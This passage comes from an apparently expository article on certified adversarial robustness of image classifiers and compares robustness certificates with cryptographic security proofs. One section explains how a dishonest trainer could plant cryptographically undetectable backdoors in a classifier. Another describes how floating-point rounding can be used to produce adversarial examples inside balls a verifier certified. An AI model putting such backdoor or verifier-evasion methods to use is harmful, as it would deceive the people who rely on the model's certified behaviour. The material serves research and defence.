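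At the smaller radius, the two-billion-parameter network is only half a point ahead of BRONet, which has less than a twentieth of the parameters but was also trained on generated images. The improvement is much clearer at radius 1.

Certified accuracy keeps improving with size if the network grows wider. In tests on 400 of the ImageNet classes at radius 1, four doublings from 64 million parameters to a billion raised it from 22.9% to 30.0%, and each doubling added 1.6 to 2.0 points. Extra depth stopped helping, and going from 64 to 128 layers lowered certified accuracy slightly, from 26.9% to 26.8%.

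Certification is therefore no longer limited to small image classifiers. Smoothing had already worked on a network with 857 million parameters, and LipNeXt has more than twice as many and needs no sampling. But the certified radii are still small. A radius of 36/255 covers a change of 36 steps to a single 8-bit colour value, or of one step to each of 1,296 values. At radius 1, the two-billion-parameter network certifies less than half as many pictures as diffusion denoising did in 2022, and it misclassifies 59% of unaltered pictures. Its last doubling in size added 1.3 percentage points of certified accuracy, and at that rate it would need about 25 more doublings to match diffusion denoising.

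## Limits that hold for every certification method

Some of the obstacles described so far, such as the convex relaxation barrier, are specific to particular methods of proof. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues, 2022) argues that smoothing's poor results on large images are also specific to the method of proof. Other limits would remain even with a perfect verifier, because they depend on where the true boundaries between classes lie and on how much data, how many parameters and how much computation it takes to learn a robust classifier.

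### When the correct answer changes

If a certified ball is large enough to contain an image from a different class, the correct label changes inside the ball. The certificate guarantees that the network's label stays the same throughout, so it also proves that the network misclassifies some image in the ball.

Under the l-infinity distance, no classifier can have certificates at a radius of 0.5 or more for two pictures that it puts in different classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who may change each value by 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey.

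The problem starts earlier on MNIST. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for invariance-based adversarial examples, where a small change alters what a picture shows but not the network's answer. In the panda example, the picture still showed a panda but the answer changed. For each of 100 test digits, their program searched the training set for the closest digit of a different class, allowing for slight shifts and rotations, and then made the test digit more like it within the allowed radius. One of the researchers also edited 50 digits by hand. Forty people then classified a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

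| l-infinity radius | Successful changes by the program | Successful changes by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

People can still read most digits after changes of this size, but someone who tries to turn one digit into another often succeeds.

Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4. On pictures made by the program at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people's labels only 63% of the time. On pictures made by hand, it agreed with people's labels 12% of the time. The proof behind the 87% was correct, but many answers that counted as right were wrong in people's judgment.

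A network can get such certificates by rounding its inputs. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, so rounding every pixel to black or white undoes any change smaller than 0.5. If an attacker draws a new stroke in medium grey, a person notices it, but the rounding erases it. Training for robustness seems to encourage this insensitivity to visible changes. On the program's successful changes at radius 0.3, an ordinary network's labels matched the people's 33% of the time, and an adversarially trained network's never did.

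Choosing a smaller radius helps, but no single radius suits every change. In one ImageNet example, an l2 change of length 19 replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, while a random change of the same length was invisible. A classifier certified at that radius around the goldfinch image would have to label the pineapple a goldfinch. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a distance measure without this defect would be as hard to construct as a perfect classifier, because one could use it to label every picture correctly from the nearest labelled example.

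### How far apart the classes are

Researchers usually certify radii much smaller than 0.4. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether the classes in common image datasets are far enough apart for these radii by measuring the l-infinity distance between each training image and the nearest one with a different label. Balls of equal radius around two images cannot overlap if the radius is less than half the distance between the images.

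| Images | Usual radius | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance is 27/255, more than three times the larger of the two usual radii. The figures exclude a few bad images, such as duplicates with conflicting labels. SVHN had three of these among 73,257 images.

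Yang and colleagues also proved that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when the classes are at least 2r apart, because some classifier is then perfectly accurate and robust up to radius r. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. A picture of a cat is at least 2r from every other class. After a change smaller than r, it is less than r from the cat class and more than r from every other class, so its label stays the same.

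*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that any method that requires robustness must give some inputs the labels of their neighbours, which raises the error that even the best classifier must make. The disagreement with Yang and colleagues is about how far apart the classes are. If they are more than 2r apart, no input has a neighbour of another class close enough to matter, and the extra error is zero. Yang and colleagues could measure only the images in existing collections, and closer pairs may exist among images that nobody has collected.

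Their measurements also leave out edited pictures. Two photographs of different things may be far apart, yet an attacker can make a convincing picture that lies between them. Tramèr and colleagues cite an experiment in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, which is close to the 27/255 in the table. Smaller changes can make some pictures ambiguous. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a small test with three people and GPT-4, in which some attacked CIFAR-10 pictures no longer showed the labelled object clearly, or showed something else as well. Average human accuracy was about 90%, close to the ceiling that the paper's scaling law predicts for networks.

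The best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 8/255 is about 40%. Even if the highest achievable accuracy is closer to 90% than 100%, the position of the classes relative to each other explains only a small part of the shortfall.

### The extra data that robustness needs

Yang and colleagues' classifier has to know every possible picture of a cat, but a real network has to learn from examples. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that, for a simple artificial task, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning.

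Suppose each picture has 10,000 values. One class has a fixed pattern of plus and minus ones, and the other class has the reverse pattern. Each picture is its class's pattern plus random noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner can build a good classifier from a single labelled picture by using its values as weights. The classifier multiplies each value of a new picture by the corresponding weight, adds up the results, and answers "same class" if the total is positive. For two pictures of the same class, the patterns contribute about 10,000 to the total and the noise typically shifts it by about 2,600, so the answer is nearly always right.

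An attacker who may change each value by 0.5, a tenth of the noise, can lower the total by half the sum of the weights' absolute values, or about 20,000. The weights are mostly noise, and each one adds to the drop. If the learner averages ten labelled pictures instead of one, much of this noise cancels out. The same attack then lowers the total by only about 7,500, and the classifier is still correct more than 99% of the time.

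Schmidt and colleagues proved that every learning method needs extra data to be robust. When the noise is about as large as learning from one picture can tolerate, the number of pictures needed for robustness grows roughly with the square root of the number of values in each picture. This result depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial task, where every value is +1 or −1, one example is enough to train a robust classifier that rounds its input first. This may be why MNIST is so much easier than other collections.

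Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed a more extreme task. Each input has 26 values of +1 or −1, and an arbitrary table assigns a label to each of the 67 million combinations. A 27th value is tiny, and its sign indicates the label. An ordinary learner uses this sign to classify every input correctly. An attacker can erase the 27th value with a tiny change, after which the label can only be determined from the table. A million examples cover at most 1.5% of the table, and the learner has to guess the rest, so its robust accuracy stays below 51%. Each additional ±1 value doubles the size of the table, so the data needed for robustness grows exponentially.

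Prach and Lampert found that more training data reliably improved robust accuracy on the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also found directions in pixel space along which CIFAR-10 images hardly vary, but which still contain enough information for good ordinary accuracy. A robust classifier can't use these directions because a small perturbation can hide the differences between images along them. LipNeXt's results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation, since extra training images helped it more than extra parameters did.

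### Why smooth networks may have to be large

To fit n training examples, a network generally needs about n parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that it needs far more if its output must also change slowly. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the law is

Lipschitz constant ≥ √(n × d / p)

where d is the number of values in each input and p is the number of parameters. A Lipschitz constant near 1 therefore takes about n × d parameters. With a hundredth of that number, the constant is at least ten times as large, and the same gap between two scores certifies only a tenth of the radius.

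The proof assumes that the training labels contain some randomness and that the network fits them more closely than perfect knowledge of the task would allow, which means that it has memorised part of the noise. It also assumes that the network's parameters are not extremely large and that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions under which any function that changes slowly is nearly constant over almost all inputs.

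The law follows from these assumptions by a counting argument. Any one function with Lipschitz constant K is nearly constant on most inputs, so it can match random labels only by luck, and the chance that it matches all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/K²). A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so p must be at least about nd/K² for one of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting the labels.

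Bubeck and Sellke applied the law to the MNIST images of digits, in a calculation they call highly speculative. Pictures of digits vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so they replaced the 784 pixels with an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150. With 60,000 training images, the law then gives 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments with adversarial training, accuracy under attack had jumped from 10% to 90% at about 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. The law's estimate was therefore roughly right, and much closer than that of the old rule of one parameter per example.

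Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness can't settle whether the two billion parameters of the largest LipNeXt network are enough for ImageNet. They estimated that ImageNet requires 10 to 100 billion, which is 5 to 50 times as many. But that estimate assumes 14 million images, and the version of ImageNet that most researchers train on has only about 1.3 million, which lowers the requirement to between 1 and 10 billion. The estimate also assumes an effective dimension in the thousands. Bubeck and Sellke mention another estimate of the dimension, about 40, which would lower the requirement further, to about 50 million parameters.

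Later work has changed the assumptions. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, proved a version for arbitrary bounded data, but its lower limit is only √(n/p), without the factor d that made the requirement so large. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) recovers the original formula for a wider family of distributions, under an extra condition on the class of networks. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), other researchers have extended the law from squared error to the losses common in classification. The law also does not apply if training stops before the network starts to memorise the noise. It gives only a minimum, so a large enough network may still not be robust.

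### Robust classifiers that nobody can find

Even with enough data and a large enough network, training might take an impossible amount of computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why networks are vulnerable: no robust classifier exists, learning one takes too much data, learning one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right method yet. They thought a shortage of data was an unlikely reason. If one of N candidate classifiers is robust, a learner with unlimited time can identify a good one from a number of examples proportional to log N, which is modest under common assumptions about the data. The number is much larger for Prach and Lampert's task, which has one candidate for each of the 2 to the power of 67 million possible tables.

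Bubeck and colleagues then constructed a task where there is enough data but not enough computation. Their proof covered only learning methods that rely on averages over the data, as most do. A follow-up paper, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018), covered every efficient method by borrowing an assumption from cryptography.

The follow-up task is to separate the output of a pseudorandom generator, like the one in the stream cipher, from truly random strings. An extra bit at the front of each string shows its class, so an ordinary learner can classify every unaltered string correctly by reading that bit. An attacker can change the bit, so a robust classifier has to tell generated strings from random ones by the rest of the string. Cryptographers assume that no feasible program can do this without knowing the two large primes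 whose product the generator uses. The primes are a trapdoor, and anyone who knows them can recognise the generator's output quickly. A fast, robust classifier therefore exists, with the primes built in, but a learner who sees only examples cannot find it unless the cryptographic assumption is false.

In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) noticed a weakness in this example. If the attacker also changes some bits of the string, the classifier has to try every combination of bits that might have changed, which is feasible only if the number of changed bits is small and fixed. They fixed this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that the original string can be recovered. In their version, an efficient robust classifier exists even if the attacker changes an eighth of all the bits, but learning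 one is still infeasible. Their result assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This is the weakest common assumption in cryptography. They also described tasks in which a robust classifier exists but is too slow to use.

All these tasks are artificial, and Degwekar and colleagues gave a reason to doubt that natural ones behave the same way. They proved that if a task has an efficient robust classifier that is infeasible to learn, the task yields a one-way function, and therefore shared-key encryption. If the task has certain further properties, it also yields a form of public-key encryption. They would be very surprised if image classification tasks yielded encryption schemes. They guess, optimistically, that robust image classifiers can be learned efficiently and that nobody has found the right method yet.

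The theorem counts a task as "infeasible to learn" only if one efficient attacker can defeat every classifier that anyone could efficiently learn. Image classification might be hard in some weaker sense that doesn't yield a cipher. There is also some evidence that cryptographic hardness can occur in ordinary machine learning. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that random linear layers, which engineers use to compress data, contain problems as hard as those behind some modern encryption. However, this result concerns a component of certain networks rather than the images they classify.

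### Attackers with limited computing power

Computational hardness could also help the defender. The certificates described so far rule out every adversarial example in a ball, including ones that no attacker could find. Shannon's perfect secrecy was similarly strict, and cryptographers could use much shorter keys once they required security only against attackers with limited computing power. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, asked whether robust learning could benefit in the same way.

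They showed that it can, again for a task designed for the purpose. Every input carries a digital signature, a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The classifier rejects the input if the signature doesn't match. An attacker who alters the input therefore has to forge a new signature, which is infeasible. Adversarial examples still exist, because the signature is short and an attacker with unlimited time could find a valid one by trying every possibility. A certificate of the usual kind is therefore impossible for any such classifier, even though no real attacker can fool it.

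Garg and colleagues also constructed a task in which the classifier must answer every input. An attacker with unlimited computing power makes its answers worthless, but one with limited power almost never succeeds. They also proved a converse, that NP must contain hard problems if limited attackers do noticeably worse than unlimited ones on any task. This kind of robustness would therefore rest on an unproven assumption, as cryptographic security does.

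One suggestion is to look for certificates against attackers with limited computing power, which might guarantee more than present certificates do. It is not yet known whether this is possible for images. Photographs don't come with cryptographic signatures, and even if a camera signed its pictures, the signature wouldn't reveal a sticker put on a road sign before the picture was taken. For ordinary image classifiers, attackers have usually found adversarial examples easily when they existed, so there is little sign yet of a natural gap between the examples that exist and those a limited attacker can find.

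### Networks that only look robust

Many organisations use networks trained by others. A bank, for example, might hire a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a dishonest company could keep secret control over such a classifier. With a secret key, the company could get any application approved by changing a few minor details, such as the last digits of the requested amount. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test could distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one without the key.

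If honest training produces a perfectly robust classifier, a malicious trainer can use an undetectable backdoor to produce another that looks just like it but has an adversarial example close to every input. Goldwasser and colleagues call this a significant roadblock to certifying a given classifier.

To see why by reduction, suppose an efficient and sound verifier certifies 60% of the test inputs for the honest classifiers. It can't certify any input for a backdoored classifier at the same radius if the backdoor's changes fit inside that radius. Anyone could then detect the backdoor by running the verifier, which contradicts the theorem. So the verifier must also fail on nearly all inputs for the honest classifiers, however robust they are.

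Any certificate issued by a sound verifier remains valid despite the theorem. If bound propagation or a Lipschitz bound proves that the network's answer is constant over a ball, the ball contains no adversarial example, regardless of who trained the network. The same reduction, applied in reverse, shows that if certified training produces networks that an efficient verifier can certify, a backdoor within the certified radius can't be undetectable. The theorem also doesn't limit a complete verifier with unlimited time.

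Accuracy under attack is much more vulnerable to backdoors. Suppose honest training guarantees a network with no adversarial examples. In one version of the result, every input to the backdoored network then has an adversarial example, but no efficient attack can find one without the key. A user's failed attacks therefore don't show whether the trainer, who holds the key, can find one.

Smoothing, which averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of the input, still protects the user because its guarantee holds for any base classifier, including a malicious one. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that smoothing removes any backdoor that relies on changes much smaller than the noise. But a trainer who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes, and adding enough noise to remove that backdoor may make the classifier useless.

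The extent of the threat depends on what the user can inspect. If the user can only submit inputs and see the answers, the theorem covers every kind of network. For users who can examine all the weights, Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random weights. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in one of these two cases, an attacker without the key can find better adversarial examples than the key's owner can, so the honest networks were not robust to begin with. Their 2026 theorem covers a class of deep networks and holds even against users with unlimited computing power, but its backdoor gives the trainer pairs of different inputs with almost the same output, called invariance-based examples.

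These results concern a dishonest trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues think that planting a backdoor by corrupting the training data would probably leave detectable traces. But in their constructions for users who can examine all the weights, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The bank would therefore need more than a proof that the company ran the agreed program on the agreed data. It would also have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that the company chose them honestly.

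## The two kinds of guarantee side by side

In the 2019 talk where he called machine learning "crypto pre-Shannon", Carlini compared attack success rates in three fields. A good cipher limits attacks to a success rate of 2^−128, and cryptographers call it broken if someone reaches 2^−127. In system security, which protects operating systems and other ordinary software, the two figures are 2^−32 and 2^−20. In machine learning they are 2^−1 and 2^0, so the best defences fail about half the time and broken ones fail every time.

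An attack with a success rate of 2^−127 would be useless in practice, but it would still alarm cryptographers. Carlini explained why in *The Adversarial Mind*, a February 2025 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. Finding a 128-bit AES key in 2^127 steps instead of 2^128 would still take until after the heat death of the universe, but attacks only get better. Somebody might later reduce the number of steps to 2^125, and at 2^80 a government could probably carry out the attack.

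Carlini credited the comparison to David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia. An early version, in *Shrinking and Exploring Adversarial Search Spaces* (Evans, 2017), listed the chance that a random guess succeeds as 2^−128 for cryptography, 2^−32 for system security, and 2^−11 or 2^−6 for machine learning. It also described proofs as "required" in cryptography, "common" in system security, and "rare!" in machine learning. Eight months later, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018) changed the last entry to "making progress?"

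The exponents don't all measure the same thing. For a cipher, 2^−128 is the chance that one guess at the key is right, and it's the same for every message. The 2^−1 for machine learning is an average over pictures, since the attack works on some and fails on others. If a picture has a certificate, the attack can never work within the certified radius. The comparison is therefore loose, but the gap is so large that a fairer measure would hardly change the impression.

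Carlini also used the phrase "pre-Shannon" because machine learning has no exact definition of a change that shouldn't matter, just as cryptographers had no exact definition of secrecy before Shannon. He showed several altered versions of a picture, all at an l2 distance of 75 from the original, presumably because equal distances can look very different to a person. In a later talk, *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, he added that networks also do worse than people on pictures that differ from the training data for reasons unrelated to an attack.

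### Carlini's later views

The certificates have changed more than Carlini's view has. In his talk *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini (2022) named certified robustness on ImageNet as the result that surprised him most. He and his colleagues published their diffusion method the same year. But he also complained in the talk that after more than six years, researchers were still publishing defences that undergraduates could break, whereas cryptographers had arrived at AES, which he called "basically perfect", in less than six years.

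In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2024 talk to alignment researchers, Carlini showed that the best accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 had risen steadily until 2020 and then levelled off. The field had written about 9,000 papers in ten years. In January 2025, on the Security Cryptography Whatever episode *Cryptanalyzing LLMs with Nicholas Carlini*, he repeated his comparison of security in bits: 128 for cryptography, about 20 for system security and one for the best image classifiers. A month later he told Cognitive Revolution that he expected models to stay roughly as vulnerable as they were, although he still had some hope of new ideas. He also warned that analogies between fields are risky, because the differences probably outnumber the similarities.

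These are the main differences between the two kinds of proof:

| | Security proof in cryptography | Robustness certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | Some problem is hard, and the attacker has limited computing power | No hard problem, and unlimited computing power for the attacker |
| Scope | Every message sent under a random key | One input and the ball around it |
| Cost of more protection | Slightly more work for the user, exponentially more for the attacker | Exponentially more work for the defender, or lower accuracy |
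| Many uses | Tiny losses add up and stay tiny | Many inputs have no certificate to begin with |
| Freedom of design | Anything that encrypts and decrypts correctly | A trained network that has to agree with people |

### Assumptions and scope

Szyller (2026), in *Pinky Promise or Ironclad?*, distinguishes cryptographic security from "we tried to hack it and failed", because anyone who breaks a scheme has also solved a hard problem. This argument fits public-key schemes better than it fits AES. For AES, as Carlini pointed out in the interview, cryptographers have proved only that some known methods, such as differential and linear cryptanalysis, are no faster than trying every key. Those proofs apply to the whole cipher but cover few methods of attack, while a robustness certificate covers every method of attack but only for small changes to one picture.

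A certificate therefore has the stronger foundation, because it holds against an attacker with unlimited time, as Shannon's perfect secrecy does. A proof that P equals NP would remove the theoretical basis of nearly all modern cryptography, but every existing certificate would remain true. New certificates might become easier to get, because exact verification is NP-complete and would then have a fast algorithm, at least in theory.

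A certificate has a much narrower scope than a reduction, which covers every message a user will ever send. A picture without a certificate has no guarantee. This matters because attackers can often choose their targets. Evans (2019), in *FOSAD Trustworthy Machine Learning*, reported an experiment on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network that the attacker could only query. An attacker who took the pictures in random order needed about 24,000 queries to find adversarial examples for ten out of 1,000 pictures. An attacker who first prepared adversarial examples on other networks, and used them to find the easy pictures, needed only about 20 queries.

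Even if the average picture is hard to attack, a network may offer little protection against an attacker who needs only a few successes and can look for easy pictures. A cipher has no easy messages to find, as long as the key is random and the assumption behind its security proof holds.

Global robustness, as Cullen and colleagues describe it, extends the guarantee to pictures that nobody has seen yet. Whenever two inputs lie within a distance ε of each other, a globally robust network either gives both the same answer or gives no answer for at least one of them. A designer can achieve this by limiting the network's Lipschitz constant and having it answer only when the gap between its top two scores is large enough to certify a radius of ε. An attacker can still provoke a refusal, but can't turn one answer into another with a change of at most ε.

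This is much closer to what cryptographers offer. With message authentication, for example, the receiver checks a tag and rejects any altered message. But the receiver accepts practically every unaltered message, while a globally robust network would have to reject many unaltered pictures. If the largest LipNeXt network answered only when it could certify an l2 radius of 1, it would reject or misclassify more than three-quarters of ImageNet pictures.

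### What more protection costs

Adding one bit to a key doubles the attacker's work without making the message harder for the receiver to read. Robustness certificates have no equivalent setting. In randomized smoothing with fixed noise, the defender's work grows exponentially, and defenders need about 90 times as many noisy copies of an input to raise the largest radius they can certify from 3.81σ to 4.81σ.

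Other ways to enlarge the radius, such as adding more noise or training the network for a larger ball, need less computation but lower the accuracy.

The size of the network may be the closest equivalent to key length. But each doubling of LipNeXt's size added at most two percentage points of certified accuracy, while doubling a key's length squares the number of keys an attacker has to try.

### Adding up many uses

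A cipher has to stay secure over billions of messages, so cryptographers need to know how quickly small risks add up. They work this out with a hybrid argument, which is the name for the proof about many separate seeds, where the cryptographer replaces the generated strings with random ones, one at a time. If a single replacement changed an attacker's chances by more than some small number δ, anyone could use that attacker to build a tester that beats the generator with an advantage above δ. If the generator is good enough to rule this out, the loss is at most δ per message. For a billion messages (about 2^30) and δ = 2^−80, the total is

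2^30 × 2^−80 = 2^−50

or about one in a quadrillion. Cryptographers can add up losses in much the same way when they combine different parts, such as a cipher and a signature scheme, and so prove things about large protocols. According to Cakar, a student who summarised a guest lecture that Carlini gave at Harvard, Carlini said that people only know how to make secure systems by building them up from pieces they fully understand, and that machine learning doesn't have such pieces.

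Certificates compare well when risk is added up over many uses. A thousand certificates from a sound verifier are all true, so no risk accumulates. Smoothing certificates have a small chance of being false, but if the votes are unanimous, using about eight times as many noisy copies reduces that chance to 2^−80. A billion certificates then have the same total risk as the billion messages.

The trouble comes from the inputs that have no certificate. At a certified accuracy of 66%, two unrelated pictures are both correct and certified only 44% of the time, and each further picture lowers that share. Cryptographers can add up a billion small losses and still have a small total because they start from a bound like 2^−80, whereas the starting figure with certificates is about a third.

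A defence may also process the same picture in several noisy steps, and for this case researchers do have a counterpart to the hybrid argument. The theorem in *Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (2024) comes from differential privacy, a theory that limits how much the result of a computation can depend on any one person's data. Each step adds its own noise, with standard deviations σ₁, σ₂ and so on, and later steps may depend on the results of earlier ones. For the same final vote, the certified radius is the one that a single step with noise σ would give, where

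1/σ² = 1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂² + …

Two steps with noise of 0.5 each therefore count as one step with noise of 0.35, which shrinks the radius by 29%. To keep the full radius, the designer must raise the noise in each step to 0.71. For 2^30 steps, the noise per step would have to be 16,384, on images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1. The losses add up predictably, as they do in cryptography, but here each one is large enough to matter.

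*Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) fixes the total loss in advance and divides it among the steps of a diffusion model. Each step's share can depend on the earlier steps, as long as the total stays within the limit. This helps in building more elaborate defences but doesn't increase the total.

Lipschitz limits combine less well, because the limits of several networks in a row multiply, just as those of layers do.

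### Freedom of design

Cryptographers can choose almost any design they like. The user needs only that

decrypt(key, encrypt(key, message)) = message

and doesn't care what the ciphertext looks like. If a design resists proof, its designers can change it until a proof works, and if a design fails, as HAWK did, users can switch to another with the same function. Carlini gave this as a reason why the long process of attack and repair that produced AES might be harder to repeat in machine learning. A cipher only has to be hard to break, he said in the interview, while a model has to be useful first.

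The designers of certified networks have some of this freedom. They can use orthogonal layers or IBP training to get a network they can prove something about. But the network still has to recognise objects such as pandas, and the designers can't replace that task with one that is easier to analyse.

A certificate proves that the network's label stays the same for every input in the ball, which a computer can check. Ideally, it would also prove that the label is correct, but researchers have no formula that defines a label such as "panda". Evans pointed out that anyone who had a way to determine the correct label wouldn't need the classifier.

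Classifiers can fail even on tasks that have a usable definition. In experiments on PDF malware, Evans's group automatically tested whether an altered file was still harmful by opening it in an isolated copy of Adobe Reader and monitoring its behavior. They used this test to alter 500 malicious files automatically, keeping only changes that left the harm intact, and eventually got all 500 past a detector called Hidost. In the later talk, Evans reported that a single kind of insertion was enough for 162 of them.

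The group then retrained the detector on the files that had evaded it. After two rounds, it raised false alarms on 53% of the harmless files in one collection and 85% in another. Only eight of the detector's 6,987 features were robust. A detector that relies on those eight is hard to fool, but it flags too many harmless files to be useful. The researchers could specify exactly what they wanted, yet robustness still conflicted with usefulness. There may be better features that nobody has found.

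### What progress could change

Certified robustness is, however, a young field. More than thirty years passed between Shannon's theory of ciphers and the definition of semantic security, while most work on certifying neural networks against adversarial examples dates from 2017 or later. Carlini's example of AES is also a weaker criticism than it seems. In 2022 he said AES took less than six years, but in the 2025 interview he described it as the result of about twenty years of attacks and repairs, and said that people had spent thirty years breaking ciphers.

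Certified accuracy on ImageNet at an l2 radius of 0.5 also rose, from 49% in 2019 to 71.1% in 2022. In Carlini's bits, this is an increase from 1.0 to 1.8, if a failure is any picture that the network misclassifies or can't certify. The 2022 network misclassified 17.2% of the unaltered pictures, so it would reach only 2.5 bits even if it could certify every picture it classified correctly.

A network with 99.9% certified accuracy would reach ten bits, which would be an extraordinary achievement. A figure much beyond that would be hard to check, because certified accuracy is measured on a set of test pictures, and a set of 10,000 can't establish a failure rate far below one in 10,000, or about 13 bits. The 2^−128 for a cipher needs no measurement, because it comes from counting the keys and assuming that no attack does better than guessing.

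Better methods could remove some of the differences. The error rate of smoothing is already a minor problem, and Lipschitz networks can be certified without thousands of runs. Global robustness could give every input either a guaranteed answer or a refusal, and it would become practical if refusals were rare. At small radii, the known distances between classes don't prevent certified accuracy from rising a long way, and more training data would probably help. But the levelling off that Carlini showed in 2024 suggests that certified accuracy won't rise quickly with present methods, and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 it has barely moved since 2018.

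It's harder to see how progress could supply an equivalent of key length. A designer can't keep raising the radius without making the classifier less useful, because a large enough ball around an image contains pictures of other things, and better verification or training can't change that. A certificate against attackers with limited computing power might allow something closer to a security parameter, but so far researchers have built such defences only for artificial tasks.

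A better proof technique also won't specify what makes an image a picture of a panda. The two fields are most alike where engineers can write down what they want, as with the collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu, whose required behaviour they can state as conditions on five numbers. For photographs, the certificate has to rely on a distance measure that only roughly matches what people see, so Carlini's phrase still applies.

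## How a correct proof can leave a system unprotected

A theorem can be true while the system that relies on it is open to attack. Over fifteen years, Koblitz and Menezes collected such cases in cryptography and sorted them by the source of the problem: the description of the protocol, the definitions, the assumptions, the proof itself, or what users took the theorem to mean. Robustness certificates have had problems from all five sources.

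### Proofs about a slightly different system

When two Bluetooth devices pair, each sends the other a point on an elliptic curve, which is a pair of numbers x and y that satisfy a fixed equation. Each device combines the point it receives with its own secret number, and both arrive at the same key. Someone who relays the messages could replace the points. To prevent this, both devices display a six-digit number computed from the points, and the owner confirms that the two numbers match.

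In 2009 Yehuda Lindell published what he called a rigorous proof that Bluetooth's numeric comparison pairing is secure. In this procedure, two devices exchange public keys, which are points on an elliptic curve, and the owner checks that both devices show the same six digits. Nine years later, Eli Biham and Lior Neumann presented an attack that worked on all Bluetooth implementations. Lindell's proof assumed that the devices compute the digits from both coordinates of each point, but real devices used only the x-coordinate. An attacker could therefore change the y-coordinates without changing the digits, and a quarter of the time both devices ended up with a key that the attacker knew. In the version Lindell analysed, the same changes would have made the devices show different numbers with a probability of 99.9999%.

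Lindell treated the curve's points as members of an abstract group, which can be combined with each other but have no coordinates. Cryptographers often make this simplification, but here it left out the detail that the attack depended on.

Most robustness certificates also assume exact real numbers, so they don't describe the networks people actually run. A computer usually keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after every step, so the result can depend on the order of the steps. For example, with seven digits, adding 1 to 100,000,000 changes nothing, so subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards leaves 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1.

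Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point error to refute the claims of a complete verifier. They dimmed test images until the verifier could only just certify them, then searched the certified balls for adversarial examples. They tried 64 images with each of five standard programs for running the same network, and found adversarial examples in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these 82, 32 involved the program that takes the most shortcuts to save time.

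Looser bounds were safer here. CROWN, which overestimates how much a perturbation can change a network's output, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST digits but none of the dimmed ones, so it produced no false certificates for them. Jia and Rinard had to build a network specifically to make CROWN produce a false certificate.

Rounding can invalidate certificates for ordinary pictures too. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) found adversarial examples for 9,671 unaltered MNIST digits, then used an exact verifier to try to certify each digit at a radius equal to the measured distance to its adversarial example. The verifier wrongly certified 1,531 digits, or 16%. Part of the error may come from the measured distances, which also involve rounding. In a separate test on random linear classifiers, the attack succeeded about half the time with ordinary distance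 measurements, but only about 5% of the time with a rigorous upper bound on the distance.

The radii are usually off by very little. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, the error is in the thirteenth decimal place. A certificate for 0.1 that holds only up to 0.0999999999999 makes nobody less safe. Subtracting a small margin from every radius would cover such cases, but it would not restore the proof, because the error has no fixed limit. It grows with the number of operations and reached about 1,000 in an extreme example that Jin and colleagues constructed. Their remedy is to compute a lower and an upper bound for every intermediate result, always rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up. This reduced the attack's success on random linear classifiers to zero.

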